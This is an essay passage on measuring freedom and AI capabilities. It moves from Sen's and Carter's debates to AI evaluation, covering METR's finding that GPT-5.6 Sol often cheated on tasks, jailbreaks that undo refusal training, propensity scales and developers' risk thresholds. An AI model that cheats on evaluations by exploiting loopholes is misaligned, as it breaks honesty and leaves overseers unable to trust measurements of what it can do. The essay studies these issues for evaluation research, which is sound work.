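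Defenders of counting can draw a good reply to Sen from his own work. In his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987), he distinguished the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being and from its relevance to what is good for society. Defenders can say that someone with three dreadful options has a worse life than someone with three excellent ones but is just as free. The reply is strongest when a person has only one option. If the law allowed Jill no job but teaching, she might be lucky enough to like it, but she would hardly be free to choose her work.

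Sen, however, uses "freedom" for what people can actually achieve, and a man who may only hop home can't do the ordinary thing he wants. So the disagreement is partly about the word. The economist Frank Knight, whom Sen discusses in the lecture, preferred to say that a citizen too poor to buy something lacks "power" rather than freedom. Sen thinks this may not matter much, as long as people give power the right importance. A defender of counting could similarly keep the word "freedom" for the count, but would then have to admit that the count leaves out much of what a government needs to know about Jill.

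The natural repair is to rank single options by the person's own preferences, so that {*a*} ≽ {*b*} exactly when she likes *a* at least as much as *b*. Foster keeps the two weakened axioms and adds the condition that a set which offers at least as much freedom as each of two others also offers at least as much as the two combined. (His proof needs this condition only in a restricted form.) He shows that only one ranking is then left, which compares sets by their best option alone. Economists call it the *indirect utility* ranking. It errs in the opposite direction, because it implies that if Jill likes engineering best, she is no less free when the government closes every other occupation to her.

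Sen replies by distinguishing fasting from starving. Two people may eat equally little, but only the one who could have eaten is fasting. If the food disappears, she can no longer fast, so she has lost something even though she was never going to eat it. Sen suggests writing *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. When *S* shrinks to *T*, she may still choose *x*, but she now has *x*/*T*, a different achievement.

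Both the number of options and their quality seem to matter, and Foster describes some simple ways to combine them. One averages the number of options in a set with the number of all possible options that its best member equals or beats. Suppose Jill's possible options, from most to least preferred, are engineering, teaching, stealing cars and forging. Engineering alone scores (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. Teaching together with the two crimes scores (3 + 3) / 2 = 3. Jill therefore counts as freer with the second set, because the two crimes add to its score even though she has no wish to commit them. A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only if it does at least as well on both numbers and better on one, so it leaves these two sets unranked.

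None of these repairs deals with harm to others. Sen's dreadful options are dreadful for the person choosing, whereas forgery hurts whoever ends up with the false notes. If Jill wants money and doesn't mind cheating people, she may like forging more than any other occupation, and a measure based on her preferences will then treat the offer as a large gain. Jones and Sugden would instead use the preferences of reasonable people in her position. That excludes forging only if a reasonable person has some moral scruples, so it brings a moral judgement into the measure of freedom. Peragine and Romero-Medina favour the preferences available to the agent herself, which avoids deciding who is reasonable but allows Jill's greedy preferences to count again.

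### Taylor on significance and Carter on freedom as such

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued for weighing options in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). He compared Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. London had far more traffic lights than Tirana, the Albanian capital. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, while nearly all of them had to stop at red lights. If one counted the acts that each country restricted, Albania might seem the freer country, which Taylor thought plainly absurd. Religious practice matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping doesn't. He argued that comparing the two countries requires a view about which human purposes are significant.

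The political philosopher Ian Carter defends a value-neutral measure in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He starts from the claim that freedom has value beyond that of the particular things a person is free to do. A measure that weights each option by its worth can't express this claim. On such a measure, "Jill has become freer" means that Jill's options have become better, and "freedom is valuable" means little more than that valuable options are valuable. To ask whether freedom itself is worth having, we need to measure it before judging the options.

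Carter's claim is plausible partly because people don't know what they will want. In Foster's version, Jill is undecided and may later prefer either teaching or engineering. Having both options open is worth more to her than having only one, even though she will
 take only one. A society is in a similar position, since nobody can say in advance which ways of living or lines of research will turn out well.

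A neutral measure still needs a way to decide what counts as one option. The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed listing actions and dividing the number a person is free to perform by the total. If Jill is free to practice teaching and engineering but not forgery or theft, her score is 2/4. Listing "building bridges" and "building tunnels" instead of "engineering" raises it to 3/5, though nothing has changed in her life. Carter tries to avoid this by measuring how much physical action is open to a person, in space and time, and by looking at which actions she can combine.

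That gives him an answer to Taylor. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves almost all her plans for the day intact. A ban on religion, for as long as it lasts, removes every plan that includes a service, a procession or a religious school. A neutral measure might therefore give Taylor's result for Albania without relying on any judgement about the value of worship.

Defenders of Taylor's view can use voting as a harder example. Voting takes a few minutes every few years, so a law abolishing elections might prevent less physical action than a law against driving on Sundays. They can also compare the right to vote with the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Carter can reply that losing the vote is a graver loss but not a larger loss of freedom. This is consistent, but a citizen deciding which of two laws to resist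 will care more about how grave the loss is.

The argument from ignorance is also weaker for harmful options. Not knowing what will prove valuable is a good reason to keep an odd career or an unpopular religion open, but a poor reason to keep forgery open, because we already know what forgery does. Carter could answer that the option of forging adds to the value of Jill's freedom, but that the harm of forging outweighs the addition. This resembles the view, discussed earlier, that every freedom is good in itself. But his measure doesn't depend on that answer, because one can agree that the offer makes Jill freer and still hold that the added freedom is worth nothing.

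A measure that counts freedoms regardless of their value is useful even if one cares mainly about preventing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a study of domestic violence, which needs to find out whether husbands are able to beat their wives. Researchers who counted only valuable freedoms would leave out this ability. As Robeyns argued, researchers should identify the freedoms first and judge their value afterwards.

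### Rankings that hold under every acceptable weight

The judging still requires weights. In his lecture Sen called the problem of weighting capabilities "inescapably evaluational", and people with different values will choose different weights. He proposes asserting only the rankings that hold under all the weights people find acceptable. The result is a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs but not others.

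In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia, four people value a unit of literacy at ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕ of a unit of health. They compare one unit of literacy and two of health with two units of literacy and one of health. If literacy has weight *w* and health has weight 1, the first combination is worth *w* + 2 and the second 2*w* + 1, so the first is ahead by 1 − *w*. This difference is positive for all four weights, so the four people can agree on the ranking without agreeing on the weight.

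The same method works when some of the options are harmful. Suppose three towns offer their young people the following openings. For simplicity, treat all lawful jobs as equally good and all criminal openings as equally bad. Let *w* be the number of lawful jobs that one criminal opening cancels out. A town's score is then its lawful jobs minus *w* times its criminal openings. The residents disagree about *w*, but nobody puts it below ½ or above 2.

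| Town | Lawful jobs | Criminal openings | Score if *w* = ½ | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Easton | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Southwick | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |

Easton beats Southwick at any weight, since it has more lawful jobs and fewer criminal openings. Northtown also beats Southwick, by 3 − *w*. This is positive throughout the range, so its three extra jobs make up for its extra criminal opening in everyone's view. Northtown and Easton remain unranked against each other because the difference between them, 2 − 2*w*, favours Northtown if *w* is below 1 and Easton if it is above 1.

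A plain count would have given Northtown ten options and the other two towns six each. Setting *w* to −1 gives the same scores, because a criminal opening then adds as much to a town's score as a job does. There is no harm in using the count to describe what young people can do, but it is a strange way to judge the towns, and no resident judges them that way. But if *w* is positive, an extra option can lower a town's score, which violates even the weak form of monotonicity. Carter would say that such a score measures how good the options are, and that "freedom" should refer to the count or something like it.

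The method's results depend on who sets the range of weights. If one resident insisted that a criminal opening cancels out four jobs, Northtown would no longer reliably beat Southwick. Foster describes the extreme case for a related ranking, which places one set at least level with another only if it is at least as good under every preference the person might have. If she might have any preference at all, the ranking can compare two sets only when one contains the other. So somebody has to rule out eccentric weights, which is also a value judgement, though people may agree more easily that *w* lies between ½ and 2 than that it is exactly 1.

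A partial ordering also doesn't settle whether a family should move to Northtown or Easton. The family still has to decide whether one opening in crime does more harm than one lawful job does good. But the calculation shows that this is the only question about weights they need to answer, and they can answer it without an exact figure.

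## Measuring what a system can do separately from what it tends to do

In the economists' examples, Jill could have any occupation on her list by choosing it. Evaluators can't assume the same of an AI system. A language model that produces no working exploit when a tester asks for one may be unable to write it, may have misread the request, or may have refused. Robeyns advised settling what is possible before judging it, and to do that an evaluator needs a way to tell these cases apart.

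### What it means for a model to try

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. They adapt this to machines by proposing that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. This definition is value-neutral, so it applies to writing a fraudulent email in the same way as to adding two numbers.

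They explain the parts of the definition with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may be lucky, so he has to succeed reliably. If he makes mistakes in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill, so the definition requires only that he succeed in *some* set of conditions. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the request and any worked examples. Kevin may also have memorised which of the test vases are fakes, or he may call the most battered ones fakes. He could then get every answer right without being able to detect forgeries, so the definition also requires that he be *trying* to detect them.

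Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset for testing whether a model can tell causes from effects.

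A model is "trying" to add, as the word is used here, when the hypothesis that it is adding explains its output better than any rival hypothesis does. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test in which the tester varies the input and checks that the output changes when, and only when, the variation matters to the task.

Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it will give a different answer for 24 + 34 and still answer 57 if the user writes "plus" instead of the sign. If the user first tells it to output 57 whatever the question is, it will get 23 + 34 right again, but it will also answer 57 for 24 + 34. "Repeating the number it was given" then explains its output better than "adding". A model can also try to add and fail, for instance if it responds to the right numbers but makes mistakes in long sums.

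Evaluators can therefore run many tasks under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that were not attempts. If the remaining attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as evaluators discard more outputs.

They also acknowledge that the behavioural test doesn't work for everything. In translation, almost any change to the sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. And no behavioural test can separate two explanations that predict the same output in every case. Evaluators may then have to look inside the model, whose workings are hard to interpret. People therefore have to infer from evidence whether a model tried, and they may reasonably disagree when the job is complicated.

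### Refusals, filters and reliability

A model that apologizes when asked for hate speech isn't trying to write it, so its response is no evidence that it can't. Developers often train models to refuse by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the preferred kind. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most abilities, this training changes how often a model tries but not how likely it is to succeed when it tries. They point out that the training changes a model little compared with the training that came before, that a modest amount of further training can undo it, and that cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks) can get around it. Benchmarks that count refusals as failures therefore combine how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries into a single score.

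Suppose a separate filter blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability *as deployed*. They compare this to a person who can't break a vase in thick bubble wrap but still has the general ability to break vases. A customer of the filtered product mainly needs to know about the ability as deployed, while a developer deciding whether to let people download the model needs to know about the general ability.

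The definition has trouble with a model trained so effectively that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. Most people would say that this model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin offer an amendment for such cases, requiring that the model could produce the result by trying to do something it is likely to do. The amendment makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is disposed to do. The problem remains hypothetical as long as users can get around refusals.

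A more practical difficulty is how reliable a model has to be. Harding and Sharadin note that with some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in *any* situation. The reliability a user needs also depends on whether he can check the results and try again. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts. An attacker who can test each one on his own machine and makes fifty independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one that works (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A pharmacist could not use a system that calculated 5% of doses correctly. An evaluator can report the 5% without judging harm, but she has to consider how people would use the ability before she says that the model "can" write exploits.

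### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a test score supports a claim about capability only through a theory of capability, which is an account of how an ability produces the answers that evaluators observe. Most evaluations report the percentage of correct answers. Usually without saying so, they rely on classical test theory, in which an observed score *φ* is the sum of a true score *θ* and a random error *ε*:

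*φ* = *θ* + *ε*

If the errors are random and unrelated to ability, they cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson think this assumption is fairly reasonable for people but bad for AI systems, because a change of wording, settings or context can shift a model's results systematically. Adding more questions won't remove the shift if one team writes them all in the same style.

Other theories interpret the same answers differently. Item response theory accounts for each question's difficulty. Some theories assume each question requires particular skills and estimate which of those skills the model has mastered. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven open-source models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. One model was equally accurate on two of the tasks, but item response theory gave it a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions.

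The theories also produced different estimates of the models' social reasoning. Models did badly at recommending films, a task the researchers assumed requires social reasoning. Under one theory, no other skill could explain the poor recommendations, so the models scored low on social reasoning. Another theory also included world knowledge and explained many of the errors by a lack of it, so the models scored much higher on social reasoning.

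Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the theories is right. They want evaluators to publish a short card stating what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the result holds under another theory. A developer who only wants to know if yesterday's change improved the model may find this excessive. Jo and Wilson accept that quick tests are legitimate, but point out that people reuse the scores for purposes the tests were not built for. This is a particular risk with a score for writing exploits, because regulators and customers will read it too.

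### One model, three time horizons

Researchers have to decide which answers are correct before they can use any theory to interpret them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could write software (METR, 2026).

METR gives a model tasks of different lengths and estimates its *50% time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon isn't the time the model spends working. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, but it would fail at half of such tasks.

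Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same supporting software. Cheating, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, means breaking the rules or taking advantage of loopholes, and METR normally counts it as failure. R&D World reports what happened to the estimate under this rule and two others:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
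|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. One reason is that only five of the 228 tasks in the test are 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder notes, so estimates in that range are unstable. Discarding the cheating runs made this worse because it removed the data for several long tasks.

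Suppose a model makes ten attempts at twenty-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in two and cheats in four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Twenty hours is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure seems to favour discarding the runs. If a model was trying to satisfy the scoring program with a trick, it wasn't trying to do the task, so the run doesn't show whether it could have. But a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, in which case discarding those runs removes likely failures and overstates its ability. If all four cheating runs in the example were on tasks beyond the model's ability, its real success rate was 40%. An evaluator would need other evidence about those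 tasks to know whether they were. OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, gave METR access to the text that Sol writes while working through a problem. Such text may help to show what the model was trying to do in a run, but not whether an honest attempt would have worked.

Counting cheating as failure suits a customer, who wants to know how often she will get the software she asked for. But the resulting time horizon reflects Sol's habit of cheating as well as its skill. If OpenAI trained the habit away, the time horizon might rise even if the model learned nothing about programming. Counting cheating as success measures how well Sol can satisfy the scoring program by any means. That is a strange way to measure programming, but the ability is real, and someone who worries about AI systems getting around human controls would want to know about it.

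An evaluator can choose among these rules without deciding whether cheating is harmful, since she may disallow it just because it doesn't produce the software. So a definition of capability can be neutral about the value of a task, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as doing it. METR's cheating rate is also informative by itself, as a measure of what Sol tends to do rather than what it can do.

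### A formula for tendencies

More of an ability normally helps, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues turned this difference into a formula. They begin with the standard curve for ability from item response theory:

*P*(success) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test item, and *a* determines how steep the curve is. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and that chance rises towards 100% as ability grows.

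For a propensity, *θ* is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, where negative numbers mean that it seeks risk and positive numbers that it avoids it. Each item has a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ, and a system is likely to succeed if its tendency lies in the band between them:

*P*(success) = *A* · *σ*(*a*′(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) · *σ*(*a*′(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

The middle factor becomes small when the system has too little of the tendency, and the last factor becomes small when it has too much. The constants *A* and *a*′ make the probability exactly 1 in the centre of the band and about ½ at its limits. If *r* is half the width of the band, then *a*′ = *a* + *e*^(1/*r*) − 1 and *A* = 1/*σ*(*a*′*r*)².

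One item in the paper offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is the best choice for maximizing average winnings. A system that is too cautious will take the $10, and a reckless one will take the 1% chance of $500. The band for this item runs from −3 to 1, so *r* = 2. With *a* = 1, *a*′ is about 1.65 and *A* about 1.08. A system with no leaning either way (*θ* = 0) then succeeds with probability 1.08 × *σ*(4.95) × *σ*(1.65), or about 0.90. The table gives the probability for other values of *θ*. Its last row removes the band's upper limit, which turns the formula into the ordinary ability curve with a difficulty of −3.

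| Position on the scale (*θ*) | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a band from −3 to 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Success with no upper limit | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To find a system's position, evaluators give it many items with different bands and calculate the value of *θ* that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable.

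Like METR's time horizon, this formula needs a criterion of success. Choosing the 50% chance of $30 is correct only for someone who wants to maximise average winnings. A person who needs $10 for the last bus home would be sensible to take the certain money.

### What the experiments found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues created 1,412 multiple-choice items for four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). GPT-4.1 followed a written guide to set each item's band. The researchers then tested twelve models with instructions that pushed each tendency to one of seven levels, from −3 to 3, and also without these instructions.

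Most of the models did as instructed. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured one was at least 0.9. There were clear exceptions, such as Nvidia's Nemotron on introversion, with a correlation of 0.12. The models also differed without instructions. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the risk-seeking end of the scale, and it preferred red. Some of the measurements are doubtful. GPT-4o and o1 both scored −1.34 for risk aversion, but the formula fitted their answers so badly that the number means little.

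The researchers also tested whether tendencies help to predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that tended to answer everything would often be wrong. One prediction program used only each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability. Another also used the question's band for ultracrepidarianism. For models with neutral instructions, adding the band raised the average quality of the predictions from 0.673 to 0.689, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

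Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison with three tendencies on six existing benchmarks that were not designed with tendencies in mind. The program's predictions improved by 0.019 on benchmarks it had not seen, and ten of the twelve models showed this improvement. On benchmarks it had already seen, the improvement was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Tendencies seem to add a little information for questions of this sort. They expect tendencies to matter more when systems carry out long tasks by themselves, and Sol's cheating makes that plausible.

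In October 2026, Romero and colleagues published a battery of tests that extends the method to 28 tendencies. These include familiar personality traits, such as agreeableness, and some obviously connected to harm, such as the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. An example for cooperativeness describes an AI anaesthetist whose colleague, an AI surgeon, urgently needs the patient's heart-rate data. A system with a strong enough preference for working alone would withhold the data and let the patient die.

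GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 items, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged each item's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For psychopathy, only 6.2% matched exactly. As Romero and colleagues make clear, this check doesn't measure the tendencies of any AI system, and there is no independent source for the correct bands. The items also test what a system would choose in a story, and a model may choose the cooperative answer about the surgeon but behave differently when it has real work to do. METR's cheating rate comes from runs on actual tasks, so it is better evidence of a tendency, though only of the tendency to cheat.

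### Whether harm belongs on the propensity scale

If evaluators measure ability and tendency separately, they might keep the ability score neutral and account for harm in the tendency score. This resembles the view, attributed to Sen, that male strength is good in itself but open to misuse. It also fits the distinction Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 between testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and testing whether it is inclined to use them.

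The proposal works fairly well for what a system does unprompted, such as Sol's cheating and the bias of the staffing system described earlier. These outcomes can happen without anyone wanting them, a high ability score would not predict them, and the developer can best prevent them by changing what the system tends to do.

But a system's position on a propensity scale doesn't measure harm either. The band covers the range where a system succeeds at the item, and a system within that range may still do harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. On some persuasion tasks, then, a manipulative system would be inside the band and an honest one outside it. Evaluators still have to decide which tendencies are harmful, and in what circumstances.

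Misuse is a bigger problem for the proposal. Suppose a criminal asks a model for code to break into a hospital's computers, and the model writes it as readily as it would for the hospital's own security team. The model is doing what its user asked, and the same tendency makes it useful to the security team. It isn't cheating, seeking power or acting out of malice, so it could have an unremarkable score on all 28 scales in the battery and still help the criminal do a great deal of damage.

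A defender of the proposal could add another scale for the tendency to comply with harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin suggest reporting how often a model tries to do something alongside whether it can. The added scale would help predict what an unskilled criminal could get from the ordinary product. However, the criminal and a security team may send the same request, and then no compliance rate can be right for both.

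A measured tendency also holds only under the test conditions, and a malicious user will try to change those conditions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues moved most of their models along the scales with a few lines of instructions. The tendencies they tested were mostly harmless, and developers have little reason to protect those. Refusals are probably harder to shift, but jailbreaks and further training can shift them. An evaluator could respond by measuring compliance under the best prompts that an attacker is likely to find. That is very close to measuring capability, because it tests what the model does once somebody has got it to try.

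The better argument for separate scales is that ability and tendency can change independently, and one combined number hides which of them caused a result. Suppose model A writes a working exploit in 80% of its attempts but refuses 90% of requests, while model B never refuses but succeeds in only 8% of its attempts. Plain requests get a working exploit 8% of the time from either model, so a test that recorded only this rate would rank them equal. If users find a way around the refusals, A's rate rises to 80% while B's stays at 8%. A developer considering releasing the models for anyone to download should worry much more about A, but can see this only if the evaluator reports the two numbers separately.

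Measuring both ability and tendency would still miss some harm. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it, and note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it on its own. The model might explain an error message or supply a missing piece of code, and the programmer would do the rest. The model would get a low score for writing malware and show no unusual tendencies. An evaluator would have to test the programmers as well as the model to discover the danger.

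## How harmful uses decide what is tested and where thresholds lie

Evaluators cannot test every ability, so for one class of tests they choose abilities by how much damage they could do. An evaluator who tests whether a model helps inexperienced programmers write malware has decided that malware matters more than, say, help with tax returns. The score is often just the share of questions a model gets right or tasks it completes, but judgements of harm determine which abilities evaluators test and where developers set the thresholds.

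### Working back from extreme harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning behind these tests. A team at the Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread by themselves, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's skill at hacking and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted developers to routinely test whether models have dangerous abilities and whether they are inclined to use them harmfully.

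"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines an "extreme" risk by the harm it could do. Such a risk might kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupt the social and political order, for instance through a war between states or "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". The paper then lists nine abilities that could contribute to harm on this scale: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as knowing whether one is being tested) and self-proliferation.

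Shevlane and colleagues left generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off the list, although they accepted that these could matter too. A model that couldn't read would give a terrorist little help. Presumably they thought that too small a share of reading's uses are harmful to justify a special test. Long-horizon planning is a doubtful case by that standard, because people also need it for harmless projects such as building a hospital.

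They also suggested a rule of thumb: a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. This is a sensible precaution when nobody knows how many people would try to misuse the model. But the label "highly dangerous" reflects neither the probability of the harm nor any good the model might do, so developers have to consider both separately when deciding whether to release it.

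### A plain accuracy score with a threat model behind it

A judgement of harm can shape a whole test without changing how it is marked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for example, presents roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry, each with four possible answers. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right, and guessing gets 25%.

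Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They began with threat models, which describe the steps by which someone might get from an idea to an attack. A cyberattack, for example, involves gathering information about the target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, delivering it, and keeping control of the machine. Li and colleagues concentrated on finding flaws and writing exploits, because this step is often the hardest and because much less skilled people can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it. The mix of questions, and therefore a model's total score, depends on a judgment about where help from a model would do the most damage.

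Li and colleagues couldn't publish questions about the most dangerous knowledge because the questions would have helped attackers. They instead asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is one component of it.

Benefit also affected the choice of questions. The benchmark is meant both to measure knowledge and to guide researchers who want to remove it from models, so Li and colleagues mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures. They included questions on viral vectors, which researchers use to develop gene therapies. Although a medical student might disagree, they judged that wide public access to this information has little value and could do harm.

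They tested the removal of knowledge, or *unlearning*, on two open models. Their method trains a model further, so that its internal response to hazardous text becomes more like its response when told that it is a novice, while its response to other text stays the same. The training minimises a sum of two errors:

𝓛 = 𝓛(forget) + *α* · 𝓛(retain)

The first term is large if the model still responds to hazardous text as it used to, and the second is large if its response to ordinary text has changed. The constant *α* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

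| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Li and colleagues treat lower scores in the first two columns as a success and lower scores in the last as a drawback, though every number in the table is a share of correct answers. MMLU includes virology and computer security, and Zephyr's accuracy on those subjects fell sharply. Much the same knowledge therefore counted in a model's favor on MMLU and against it in the first two columns.

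People who favour neutral scores are right that Yi-34B answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly, regardless of anyone's opinion of biology. Nor would any score change if a company renamed the cybersecurity questions "security knowledge" and used them in its advertising. But the company's customers would take a high score as good news, while readers of the original paper would take it as a warning. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which interpretation is right, so an evaluator who reports it should also say why she chose the questions.

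It is less clear how much of a warning a high score should be. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps. They removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both models did about as well on those as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a fair proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least in two fairly small models, but it doesn't show that someone with that knowledge could build a weapon.

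### What the developers' frameworks count as harm

Three large developers have turned this kind of reasoning into company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
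2. Evaluators can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. People could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could put it right.

Only three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list for further research. Much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The main list therefore depends on what the company can test as well as on how severe it thinks the harm could be.

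Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised April 2026) starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow such a path. The revision added lower levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. The European Union's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires developers who sign it to always assess the same four risks, rather than letting them choose the harms.

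| Area of risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research only | no | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Manipulation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Automated AI research | yes | yes | yes | not separately |
| Systems acting against human control | research only | yes | yes | yes |

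The four lists agree fully only on chemical and biological weapons. A company may still act on a risk that its list omits. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but three months before this version took effect, the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws.

### How the thresholds are worded

Thresholds for weapons usually specify both a type of user and the harmful act the model would help them commit. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment. Anthropic similarly asks whether a model could significantly help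 people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

Unlike the thresholds for weapons, those for AI research don't mention harm, and out of context they could sound like benefits. A model reaches High at OpenAI when its effect is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The harm appears only in the companies' explanations, which say that abilities and risks might grow faster than people can oversee them. Nussbaum made some freedoms look bad by describing them narrowly enough to include an injustice. The companies do the same for weapons, but they could hardly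 do it for AI research, because they do the research they worry about every day.

Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on more than ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and the ability to carry out sabotage with disastrous long-term effects. If one copy of a model helped to train its successor and another answered questions about railway timetables, they could fall on opposite sides of this threshold, and no test of the model alone could show which side each copy was on.

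None of the three companies lets benefits offset harm in its thresholds. OpenAI mentions cures and the protection of vulnerable computers when it describes the areas it tracks, but a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release regardless of these benefits. Google and Anthropic consider benefits at a later stage. Google may accept weaker security for a model if it judges that the benefits of letting anyone download it outweigh the risks. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

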